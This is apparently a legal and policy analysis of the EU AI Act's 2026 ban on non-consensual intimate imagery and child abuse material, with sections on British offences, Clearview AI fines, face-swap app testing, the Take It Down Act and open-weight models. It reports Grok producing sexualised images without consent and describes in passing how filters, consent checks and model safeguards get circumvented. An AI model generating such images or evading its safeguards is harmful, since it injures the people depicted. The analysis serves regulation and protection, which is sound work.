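In January 2026 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on "nudification" apps after users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexualised pictures of real people and spread them on X, Musk's social network. Grok generated millions of sexually explicit images of women and children without consent, according to Euronews (2026). X announced changes to limit the spread of such pictures, but the changes reportedly did not apply to people who used Grok's built-in assistant (BABL AI, *EU Weighs Ban on 'Nudification' Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal*, 2026).

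Grok is a general chatbot, but specialised "nudification" apps already offered the same capability. Euronews reported that people had downloaded deepfake pornography apps more than 705 million times worldwide. Downloads don't show how many people used the apps or what they made, so the figure is a better measure of demand than of the number of victims.

It was unclear whether EU law already banned these tools. In IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*, a Commission official explained that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, regulates platforms' systems and processes rather than individual images. The official said an outright ban might be a matter for the AI Act. Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* reported that 61 data protection authorities issued a joint statement in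 February reminding developers that existing law applied to AI image generators. Michael McNamara, an MEP who co-led the Parliament's work on the ban, told Euronews (2026) that legislators had perceived a gap in the law.

The European Union added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, the same package that postponed the duties for high-risk systems. One covers intimate material made without consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Negotiators agreed on the bans on 7 May, and the final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July. Much of the detail is in Recital 12 of the preamble.

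Labelling, which the EU requires for many other generated images, would have done little to protect victims of intimate-image generators, because the person in the picture is harmed even if everyone knows it is fake.

### What material the ban covers

The ban on intimate material covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that depicts an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activity. Because the ban includes audio, a cloned voice in an explicit recording can fall under it even without a picture.

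According to Recital 12, "realistic" describes the person, not the scene. A credible nude picture of a politician on the moon would count, but a cartoon of the same politician would not. The body also doesn't have to match the person's real one, which is sensible because the system usually has to invent it.

The recital excludes from the ban pictures of people who cannot be identified, and partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no explicit activity. The ban therefore does not cover a generated picture of a colleague in a bikini, made without consent, even if the colleague finds it humiliating. Many Grok users had asked for pictures of this kind, so the ban would not have covered everything in the scandal that prompted it. Data protection law and national rules on a person's image may still apply.

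Article 5 also exempts edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of the sexual activity, such as a new background or better contrast. Read literally, this exempts replacing a performer's face in an explicit video with the face of somebody who has never appeared in one, because the video shows no more of anyone's body than before and the activity is the same. But the person whose face was added has gone from no exposure to complete exposure, and a court could treat the result as newly generated material about that person. Recital 12 supports that second reading, because its examples of exempt edits all enhance an existing picture. Still, the exemption would have been better if it were expressly limited to edits that leave the identity of the people unchanged.

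The ban on child sexual abuse material has no consent condition and does not require an identifiable child, so it also covers wholly synthetic material. The only exception is where national law recognises that a person had a right to do what they did. Recital 13 gives the examples of police investigating crimes and testers checking whether a system complies with the ban.

### Consent to a generated image

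The person's consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, which is essentially the GDPR's standard for biometric data. It must also cover the particular generation or manipulation, so neither posing nude for a photographer nor posting holiday pictures counts as consent to a generated video.

Some providers will want to sell tools for consensual material, for example to adult performers who license their own likeness. Under Recital 12, these providers should distribute the system in a way that lets them reliably collect the depicted person's consent and demonstrate it later. The recital describes such systems as intended for "material falling under this prohibition", which presumably means explicit material of real people in general, because systems intended for prohibited material are illegal whatever their safeguards.

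A checkbox in which the user declares that the depicted person agreed would hardly count as reliable. Consumer Reports got past such declarations at four voice-cloning services. In a stronger check, the depicted person would appear live on camera and state what they agree to, and the service would compare their face one-to-one with the uploaded pictures. As with checks on cloned voices, if the pictures show someone else, the service has to compute a face template of a person who agreed to nothing to discover this. The service would also have to establish the depicted person's age, since consent makes no difference when the person is a child.

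Recital 12 also protects some ordinary software, such as a clothes shop's try-on app that edits a customer's photograph to show a different outfit, or a hospital's simulation of the result of a breast operation. Both are lawful if they expose no intimate parts or if the person has explicitly consented to the exposure. In exceptional cases, such as an emergency, doctors may proceed without consent if the patient cannot give it. These exclusions depend on what the system produces, so labelling an undressing app as a try-on app does not exempt it from the ban.

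### When a provider is liable

Under Recital 12, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. It applies to providers only once they place a system on the EU market or put it into service, so a laboratory can train and study a model that can generate realistic nudes.

Selling an AI system is illegal if the provider intends it for unlawful material, whatever filters it contains. The rule works like a primary-purpose test. A website that offers to undress people in photographs violates this part of the ban, and terms asking users to obtain consent are unlikely to help, because the AI Act counts sales material as evidence of intended purpose.

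Any other system falls under the ban only if all of these conditions are met:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make unlawful material a reasonably foreseeable outcome.
- The outcome is reproducible, which presumably means that users can obtain it again and again, and not just through a freak result.
- Users can obtain it without significant technical modification of the system.
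- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that somebody has observed or reported.

Providers of general image generators will mostly be arguing about the last condition, as the others are easy to meet for a capable system that accepts photographs. Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards, which act at different times:

| Time | Examples in Recital 12 |
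|---|---|
| Before release | Cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse |
| When a user makes a request | Safe prompt design, guardrails on prompts, restrictions on use |
| Before the user receives the result | Classifying and filtering the output |
| Afterwards | Detecting abuse, acting on reports |

The provider doesn't have to use all of them, but its measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent unlawful material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to get round them, so a filter that users can defeat by rephrasing the request is unlikely to be adequate.

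Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The difference matters for a popular service. If users make 100,000 attempts a day and the safeguards stop 99.9 percent of them, 100 still succeed. That is a large reduction, but the people in those 100 pictures would not call the prevention reliable. Courts use recitals to interpret articles, but a recital cannot override an article, so a provider should not rely on the milder wording alone.

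The duty continues after release. Unlike the internet provider in *Cox*, a provider under the AI Act cannot safely ignore reports of misuse, because they count against it if it does not take adequate corrective measures. Those measures need only be reasonable for the system and how the provider released it, so open-source releases get more leeway. A provider that keeps control of the system, for example by offering it through a website, may also be expected to track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law.

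Under these conditions, xAI could argue that Grok is a general assistant with many other purposes. By mid-January, however, it could not have argued that intimate images were unforeseeable, and the authorities would have looked at its safeguards. If the changes at X did leave out the built-in assistant, users could still use it to make images that the company had restricted elsewhere, which would probably not count as correcting observed misuse.

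Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, and Jarovsky notes that small and medium-sized firms again face the lower of the two limits. A nudification company with an annual turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000. The lower limit makes sense for a start-up whose filter fell slightly short, but it is very lenient towards a firm whose whole business is the forbidden use.

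### When a user is liable

A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. An advertising agency may therefore use an image generator with no safeguards to draw a kettle, even if the provider broke the law by selling it. The agency is also not liable if the generator unexpectedly produces an intimate picture of a real person. If the agency gets round the safeguards of a lawful system to make such a picture, it breaks the rule, but the provider does not if its safeguards were adequate.

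The ban probably does not cover one of the most obvious culprits, a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home, because purely personal users are not deployers. That could change if the authorities decide that an act aimed at another person is not purely personal. The same conduct may still be a crime, as Recital 15 notes, and Recital 16 preserves victims' claims under national law. McNamara said the ban aims to stop the harm at source, so that victims no longer have to seek a remedy after discovering a picture (Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The ban therefore falls mainly on providers.

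### The British offences

Britain criminalised making fake intimate images of adults without consent before it criminalised the tools that generate them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create or request a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent. Holder explains in a guide for the law firm KANGS that this is an image that appears to be a photograph or film of the person in an intimate state but isn't, or isn't only, a real one. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) then added sections 66I to 66L to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Since 29 June 2026 it has been an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a generator of such images. The act also has a separate offence for generators of child sexual abuse images (*Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*).

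A generator is a "thing" for creating purported intimate images or helping to create them. It can be a program, a file or an online service. The prosecution must show that the defendant made or supplied it "for use as" a generator. The court asks whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think so. Developers therefore cannot avoid liability just by claiming that they had another use in mind.

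This definition does not depend on consent, so it covers even a tool that only helps adult performers make pictures of themselves. The maker of such a tool has to rely on a defence and prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent anyone from using it to create images without the depicted person's consent. Other defences protect people who act to prevent or investigate crime, members of the intelligence services, and staff of Ofcom, the communications regulator, who are carrying out its online safety work.

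| | EU ban on intimate material | Sections 66I to 66L |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Intended purpose, or foreseeable material without adequate safeguards | Whether a reasonable person would think the tool was for making such images |
| Building a tool without releasing it | Allowed | An offence |
| Consent | Part of the definition | Matters only for the defence |
| Safeguards | Reasonable and adequate | All reasonable steps |
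| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7 percent of turnover | 3 years in prison |

The two laws treat specialised nudification apps much alike, but they may treat general systems differently. A well-protected image generator is lawful under both, since a reasonable person would not think its maker supplied it for undressing people. If the generator had weak filters and a few known cases of misuse, the EU could act because the result was foreseeable, but a British prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the company had supplied the system for undressing people. The court could presumably consider the company's adverts and how it reacted to complaints, so a company that ignored thousands of complaints would be in a much weaker position.

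British law is harsher on individuals. Directors and managers who consent to a company's offence, or connive at it, commit it themselves. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months must also register with the police as a sex offender. The offence applies to British nationals and companies abroad, but not to foreign operators who act entirely outside the country. Hosts that unknowingly store a generator are not liable if they remove it promptly once they know about it.

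On 15 October, three and a half months after the new offences came into force, the Home Office published non-statutory guidance on them for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The act does not specify which steps are reasonable, so British courts will have to answer much the same question as European authorities.

### Vague standard or fixed list

A provider that misjudges what is "reasonable and adequate" risks a fine in the AI Act's highest category. The Act sets no numerical standard, and the state of the art advances, so a filter that was adequate in December may be inadequate by summer because a competitor has published a better one. Careful providers may respond by refusing far too much, including medical questions, sex education and art. In April the campaign group AlgorithmWatch welcomed the ban but warned that legislators had to design it so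 that it would not catch legitimate uses (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*). The exclusions in Recital 12 address much of that concern, but they don't specify how good a provider's filter has to be.

Recital 12 ties the adequacy of a provider's measures to the state of the art because a fixed list of required measures would soon go out of date. If legislators had drawn up a list in January with Grok in mind, and had required a filter on pictures that users post publicly, X could have complied while the assistant carried on as before. A fixed list would also show people exactly which measures they had to get around, and a provider that had completed the list would have no legal reason to do more when they succeeded.

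Authorities could make the standard more predictable by specifying results instead of a fixed list of measures, which would be worse than the present wording. NIST's face recognition tests, for example, measure errors without prescribing how the software should work. A regulator could likewise run a standard set of attempts at misuse against an image generator, state what share may succeed, and lower that share as filters improve. It could also set a deadline for dealing with a victim's report. Testing for child sexual abuse material would be harder, because testers would need a legal right to do it in each country.

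Guidelines would be a suitable place for such figures. The Commission published draft guidelines on how the ban applies on the day it took effect, and announced them in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The draft complements the Commission's earlier guidelines on prohibited practices and is open for comment until 8 January 2027. Providers therefore have to comply for at least five weeks without final guidelines, which is uncomfortable for a company whose system is close to what the ban prohibits.

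Companies that openly sell nudification are liable because of that intended purpose alone, so nobody has to assess their safeguards. Even so, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the day the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

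## Detecting and punishing unlawful use

Nudification sites advertise what they do, so an inspector can find them with a search engine. Most unlawful uses are harder to recognise. A supermarket camera that checks for known shoplifters looks the same as one that checks for loyalty-card holders, and a cloned voice sounds the same whether or not the narrator signed a licence. An inspector needs records to tell these uses apart, and companies keep most of them on their own servers.

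### Who can see the evidence

| Evidence | Who has it | Who else can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Gallery | The operator, or a vendor that hosts it | Data protection authorities; in the EU, each person, for their own entry |
| Consent form or voice licence | Whoever collected the face or voice | Authorities; the person concerned knows whether they agreed |
| Search logs | The deployer, and the provider if it runs the system | Authorities; courts, once a case is under way |
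| Generated picture, call or review | The user who made it | The victim, if it reaches them; the platform that carries it |

Authorities can demand the records, but they usually need a reason to suspect a particular company and have too few staff to inspect every shop. The GDPR makes inspections easier by requiring the organisation to prove consent, so an inspector can ask for the consent forms. It also lets people ask a company what data it holds about them. This works badly for a gallery of scraped faces because the company can find a face only by searching for it, so people who want to know whether Clearview AI has their picture must send it another one.

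In the United States, plaintiffs can generally obtain a company's internal documents through discovery only after a judge has found their complaint detailed enough to go ahead, so they have to write the complaint from what they can learn outside the company. In Clearview's case, they learned from *New York Times* articles in 2020, which revealed the company's methods and showed that private individuals were using its app to spy on others, as Fortune (2021) recounts. Civil liberties groups then sued in California and Illinois.

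### Clearview's gallery and its fines

Clearview collects pictures of faces from the public web and makes them searchable without the consent of the people in them. Its software saves each picture with related data, computes an embedding and stores everything in a database. When a client uploads a photograph, the system returns the pictures with the most similar embeddings, together with their related data. This description of the software comes from the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the summary of a British ruling, which puts the database at tens of billions of pictures.

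Clearview has received fines from five European authorities:

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, and €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the first decision |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

Each authority also ordered Clearview to stop processing the faces of local residents or to delete them. Authorities in Australia and three Canadian provinces issued similar orders without fines. Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* reports that Clearview was still fighting in the Canadian courts in late 2025.

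The European fines add up to roughly €100 million. According to CyberInsider, Clearview did not pay the EU fines or stop processing Europeans' data, and it appealed only in the UK. It has no office or customers in the EU, so the authorities have nothing there to seize, and American courts do not normally collect fines for foreign governments. In June 2026, Vlačihová's Czech article *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces") described the case as a test of the GDPR's enforcement tools that was not going well.

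### The British ruling and the Austrian complaint

Clearview argued in the UK that British law did not apply to it. In October 2023 a first tribunal agreed, because the company served only foreign police forces and governments. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 6 October 2025. The GDPR excludes some activities that fall outside EU law, but the judges held that this exclusion covers only matters the member states have reserved for themselves, and does not extend to a private company just because its clients are foreign governments.

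The judges also had to decide whether Clearview's work related to monitoring people's behaviour in the UK, since that would bring a foreign company with no British customers under the law. Clearview collects pictures automatically, and nobody at the company watches anyone. The Upper Tribunal held that automated collecting and sorting for possible later use can count as monitoring, even without a human watcher. It added that the law also covers a company whose processing relates to monitoring by somebody else, such as a police force that buys the searches.

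The other reading would have let any scraper escape data protection law by selling only to governments abroad. But the ruling settles only whether the British regulator, the ICO, had the power to act. The case went back to the first tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified, according to the ICO's statement *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). In December 2025 the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reported that the campaign group Privacy International argued against any exemption for companies that serve foreign police. The court has apparently not ruled yet.

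According to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026), Clearview told the Court of Appeal that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. The second argument is plausible because a photograph does not show where its subject lives, so a company that had to remove every British resident might have to remove nearly everyone. If so, regulators would probably gain more from enforcing a deletion order than from collecting the £7.5 million fine.

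In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview AI in Austria. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and Section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act punishes some misuse of personal data for profit with up to a year in prison. PPC Land reported that the complaint names Clearview's managers as well as the company, and Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) mentions jail as a possible outcome. A company with no assets in Europe can ignore a European fine with few consequences, but its managers would find an arrest warrant harder to ignore if they wanted to travel there. Austrian prosecutors would first have to take up the case, and the United States would be unlikely to extradite anyone for conduct that is not a crime under US law.

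### Clearview in American courts

Plaintiffs got further in the United States, where Clearview has its office and its customers. In May 2022 the company settled the Illinois case that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under the state's consent law. It agreed to permanently stop giving most private businesses and individuals access to its database nationwide. It also agreed to deny access to all Illinois customers, including state and local police, for five years. In addition, it agreed to stop offering police officers free trials without their employers' approval and to let Illinois residents opt out.

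The settlement brought no money to the people in the database. A separate federal class action sought damages, but Clearview could not have paid anything close to what Illinois law allows, so the lawyers negotiated a 23 percent stake in the company for the class, worth about $52 million at Clearview's valuation of $225 million. A judge approved the deal in March 2025, and the federal appeals court in Chicago threw it out in July 2026. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that, in the court's view, a representative of the nationwide class should have agreed before a judge approved such "meager" benefits. Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*, reports that the judges thought the deal served largely to preserve the lawyers' chance of a big payday.

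American law enforcement agencies outside Illinois may still use Clearview AI's product. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found that the Bureau of Indian Affairs had it running months before publishing a notice to buy six accounts for missing-person investigations. Cushing and Masnick of Techdirt count US immigration enforcement among Clearview's paying customers. The ban on Illinois police using the product expires in May 2027.

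European authorities have had more success against potential customers. In February 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview unlawfully. Such fines are easier to enforce because a police force has a known address and a budget and cannot leave the country. The threat of fines helps keep Clearview out of the European market, but Europeans' faces remain in Clearview's gallery. If a French tourist's holiday pictures are online, an immigration agent in Minneapolis may be able to identify her with a search that would be illegal in Paris.

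PimEyes, a face search engine open to the public, is even harder to pursue. It withdrew from Illinois because of the state's law, but the lawyer Brandon Wise found that its database of nearly 3 billion images still included Illinois residents, and he sued on behalf of five of them. According to Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void*, Wise's firm could not deliver the papers to the chief executive in Tbilisi or Dubai, or find anyone at the company's apparent headquarters in Belize. The plaintiffs dropped the case after nearly two years.

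### Texas and Illinois against Meta and Google

The consent laws of Texas and Illinois have produced much larger sums than any European fine for face recognition:

| Case | Sum | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook users in Illinois, 2021 | $650 million | Facebook shut down face recognition later that year and said it would delete more than a billion people's templates |
| Texas against Meta, 2024 | $1.4 billion | Meta must inform the attorney general of new activities that may fall under the biometric law |
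| Texas against Google, 2025 | $1.375 billion | Nothing new, according to Google, which said it had long since changed many of the policies |

Only part of Google's payment concerns faces and voices, because it also settled claims about location tracking and private browsing. Google had paid $100 million in Illinois in 2022 over how Google Photos groups pictures by face. Michigan Public also reports a $9 million settlement in July 2025 over an educational tool that allegedly collected students' voice and face data without written consent.

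In the Facebook case, about 1.6 million people who filed claims received at least $345 each, although critics of class actions complain that lawyers get rich while members receive very little. The Texas money went to the state.

The cases against Facebook and Meta concerned Tag Suggestions, a feature that proposed names for the faces in users' photographs. Anyone with an account could see the software recognising people, so the plaintiffs did not need a leak or an inspection to discover this. In Illinois, they then only had to show that Facebook had not obtained written releases. Meta and Google also had offices, bank accounts and millions of users in both states. They could afford to settle and could hardly have left the market as PimEyes did.

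Clearview shared some of these features in Illinois, since its method was public knowledge and its address was known. The main difference was its finances. High statutory damages are a strong threat to a company that has money and wants to stay in business, but they give victims little when the company has few assets.

The deterrent effect on large companies is also limited. The Texas settlement cost Meta about three days of its 2024 revenue. A little over four years after Facebook closed its face recognition system, the NameTag code was in the app for Meta's glasses. Meta removed the code after WIRED reported on it, before any court had a case to judge.

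### Face-swap apps in the app stores

A missing safeguard, by contrast, can be detected from outside. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, tested whether ordinary face-swap apps would put a clothed person's face on a naked body. They searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap", collected 420 apps and kept 155. Most of the 265 they excluded no longer worked, had no face swap or did not let users upload both pictures.

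The researchers gave each app four pairs of pictures, each showing a person and a matching nude body. The people were a light-skinned man, a light-skinned woman, a dark-skinned man and a dark-skinned woman, all AI-generated to avoid harming anyone real. The researchers used the apps as a customer would, paying where necessary, and did not try to get round any filters.

| Result | Apple | Google | Total |
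|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all four swaps | 68 of 85 | 41 of 70 | 109 |
| Refused some | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Refused all | 10 | 20 | 30 |

In half of the 16 apps with inconsistent filters, the filter failed only on pictures of dark-skinned people. One app in this group, Reface, has more than 100 million installations on Android alone.

The 30 apps that refused everything passed an easy test, and a determined user might still get past some of them. The true number of unsafe apps is probably higher, because the study used a single search term and left out apps that swap faces only in videos. But some apps might have treated pictures of real people more strictly than generated ones.

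After press reports, Apple and Google had already removed many apps that openly advertised undressing people. The removals didn't affect the apps in the study, because none of their store descriptions mentioned nudity. Google requires apps with generative AI to block forbidden content, and Apple has no comparable specific rule, which may explain part of the difference between the stores. But 59 percent of the study's apps from Google's store failed, so Google evidently does not test them thoroughly. The news site Indicator, quoted in beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026), put downloads of the unsafe apps from Google's store at almost 60 million. It also found that many developers advertise on pornography sites while keeping their store descriptions harmless.

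An app's terms, privacy policy and popularity did not predict whether it was unsafe. Of the 155 apps, 38 had terms requiring users to get the consent of the people in their pictures, but these apps were no more likely than the others to have a filter. Daffalla and colleagues therefore recommend that the stores test a sample of apps regularly and that legislators protect good-faith testers from prosecution.

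The EU's new rule on intimate images is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on consent, because someone can test an app with a few pictures, without seeing a gallery, a consent form or a log. Since 2 December, an app that lets users make such images without an adequate filter has probably been illegal in the EU, unless the courts read the exemption for edits literally. In the United States, Minnesota passed the first state law against nudification apps in April 2026, and Daffalla and colleagues expect it to test how far the First Amendment allows such bans.

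Authorities would still have to find the developers. Only 3 of the 70 Android apps came from the United States, and the largest groups came from India and China, so a store can refuse to list an app much faster than a court can act. At least 81 apps send users' pictures to a server for processing, according to their privacy policies, so their developers cannot claim that all the processing happens on the customer's phone, out of their sight.

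### The Take It Down Act

American federal law concentrates on publication. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated images. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty and can seek up to $53,088 per violation.

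The 48-hour rule deals with the missing consent record by relying on the person in the picture. Their request has to identify the image and include a signed statement that they believe in good faith that they did not consent to its publication. The platform doesn't have to investigate, and has little time to do so. Free-speech advocates warn that people will use such requests to remove lawful material. The NO FAKES Act would reduce that risk by penalising false notices.

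The FTC (2026) reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the removal duty, and then sent warning letters to 12 nudification sites. In the letters, dated 20 May, the agency told the sites that they appeared to have no process for removal requests and gave them 48 hours to explain how they would comply. The letters were not formal findings of a violation. In September the agency was still asking the public to report platforms that ignored requests (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). It has apparently not yet sued anyone over the duty.

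That duty does little about nudification tools. The act applies to services that mainly host users' content, or that regularly publish or make available intimate images without consent. Daffalla and colleagues think the act probably doesn't cover face-swap apps, which give the picture to the user and publish nothing, or app stores, which host only the software. The FTC reads the act more broadly for the 12 nudification sites. Even if the FTC is right, a site could comply by adding a removal form and keep generating pictures.

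Prosecutors have got further with the criminal part of the Take It Down Act. James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty in April 2026 and became the first person convicted under the act. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images and sent fake pornographic videos of one of them to her co-workers. The Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* states that he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models installed on his phone. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a judge sentenced him to 15 years in September.

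Little of that sentence can be due to the new act, which allows at most two years for publishing a forgery of an adult and three for one of a child. Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. His victims received the messages and reported him to the police, so investigators did not have to detect the AI use. Someone who had made the same pictures and kept them to himself would have been much harder to find, and would not have broken the publication rule.

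In June 2026 US authorities seized two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of famous women. According to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, Italian police alerted the Americans, who shared their evidence with France under an international convention on cybercrime. French police arrested a suspect in Nice and seized cryptocurrency.

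This cooperation worked across three countries, while five European authorities have been unable to collect from Clearview. Anyone could view the site's pictures, so investigators could see the offence without access to private records, and both the United States and France treated it as a crime. An American company runs the registry for all .com addresses, so an American judge could order the site names seized. Clearview's searches, by contrast, are not public, and American agencies pay for them. The seizure removed only the two site names, and anyone with copies of the pictures could publish them under a new one, so the arrest in Nice may have mattered more.

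## Open weights: what can still be enforced

The authorities seized CFAKE.com but could not seize the pictures that visitors had already saved. Developers who regret publishing a model likewise cannot take back the copies people have downloaded. In August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice, a set of speech models that turn a script into a conversation between up to four people, copying each voice from a short recording. On 5 September it took the code offline. Microsoft said people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" but did not describe those uses.

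Microsoft's page describing the VibeVoice models limited them to research and ruled out impersonating anyone without their explicit, recorded consent. The software added a spoken disclaimer and an inaudible watermark to each recording. But Microsoft released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software as long as they pass the licence on with it. The licence does not mention research or consent, so people who had downloaded VibeVoice could lawfully republish it.

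After Microsoft closed its speech-generation project, volunteers put up a copy of the code and kept working on it. The larger model disappeared from Microsoft's page on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, but other accounts there offered copies, so the withdrawal mainly affected people who had not yet heard of the model. The smaller model stayed on Microsoft's page. Microsoft later reopened the project without the code for generating speech.

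The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, points out that users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded and that its developer can no longer recall it. The law then has to act on the people between the developer and the victim.

### From the developer to the caller

Suppose a scammer uses a model like VibeVoice to phone a mother in her daughter's voice. One company developed the model, a volunteer altered it, a platform hosted the altered copy, and the scammer used an app that a small firm built on that copy.

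The developer has few duties. The AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50. For speech, the relevant exception is Article 50's duty to mark output. However, that duty applies to systems, and under Recital 97 a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. A package with a working demo therefore probably counts as a system, but a bare file of weights probably does not.

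The Act also has duties for general-purpose models. To identify these models, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the Commission looks for more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations in training and the ability to generate language, as text or audio, or to turn text into images or video. The guidance excludes models that can do only a narrow range of tasks, such as transcribing speech, so a model that only reads scripts aloud would probably be excluded too, even though it generates language as audio.

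Even if it did not, its developer would be exempt from the duties to write technical documentation and to inform companies that build on the model. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that this exemption requires the developer to make no money from the model and to publish its parameters, its architecture and information on its use. The developer would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The most capable models, classed as having systemic risk, get no exemption. None of the remaining duties for an ordinary open model concerns the consent of the people whose voices it copies.

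The developer of a general voice model would pass the tests on design, use and marketing in the NO FAKES Act, which is still a bill in the United States. In Tennessee, the developer's liability could depend on how a court reads the word "function".

The volunteer who altered the model is harder to classify. Under the Commission's guidance, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model may become its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the $10^{23}$ threshold, a third is about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. A home graphics card that performs 100 trillion operations a second would need more than ten years to do that many. Tuning a model to one singer takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so the rule will rarely apply to a hobbyist.

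The Bundesnetzagentur notes that placing a system on the market under the AI Act means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. Microsoft's free release was arguably commercial, since a software company published it as part of its business. A student who uploads an altered copy as a hobby is probably not engaged in a commercial activity, but may still be liable under Tennessee's act if the copy is tuned to one person's voice without permission, or under Britain's new offence if it generates intimate images.

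Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argue that whoever removes a model's safeguards should be liable instead of the original provider. This is fair, but it leaves an enforcement gap, because the original provider is identifiable and has complied with the law, while the person who removed the safeguards may be anonymous.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material that users upload as long as it removes the material promptly once it knows about it, and governments may not require it to monitor everything. A notice about a general voice model achieves little because the model is lawful, but a notice about a model of one named singer is more likely to work, depending on national law.

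California has gone further with an amendment to its AI Transparency Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It forbids platforms that offer model weights or source code for download from knowingly offering generative systems that don't put hidden disclosures, such as watermarks, in their output. It isn't obvious what a host must check, though, because weights do nothing until a program runs them, and in many cases that program, not the model, adds the watermark.

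The app seller is in the weakest position. By putting an AI system on the market under its own name, it becomes a provider and must meet the marking duty even if the model inside was free. If it builds a high-risk system, such as one that searches street video for faces, it must also document components it did not make. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, as amended in July, normally requires component suppliers to help by written agreement, but it exempts those who publish their components under open-source licences, unless the components are general-purpose models. A security firm that uses a free face-matching network must therefore document the whole system itself, and the network's developer is not obliged to help.

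An app seller also has to advertise, take payment and usually appear in an app store, which leaves evidence that a volunteer's upload does not.

A scammer who calls with an AI-generated voice commits fraud whichever model produced it, and in the United States also breaks the telephone rules on artificial voices. In the EU, people who publish deepfakes in a professional capacity have had to disclose them since August 2026, but private users have no such duty. A caller who runs the model at home is hard to find because they leave no account or log with any AI company, so investigators have to start from the phone number or the bank transfer.

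### Image generators and the release strategy

The law requires more of developers of open image generators. Article 5's ban on intimate images made without consent, including the duty to take adequate precautions against foreseeable misuse, applies in full to open-source systems.

Under Recital 12, a provider whose safeguards have been circumvented must take corrective measures only if they are reasonable for the system, "including its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". A company that runs its generator on a website can close accounts and quickly update the filter for everyone. A company that has published the weights can release a safer version, withdraw the old one from its own page and ask hosts to delete copies, but it cannot update or delete the copies on people's computers, a limit the recital allows for.

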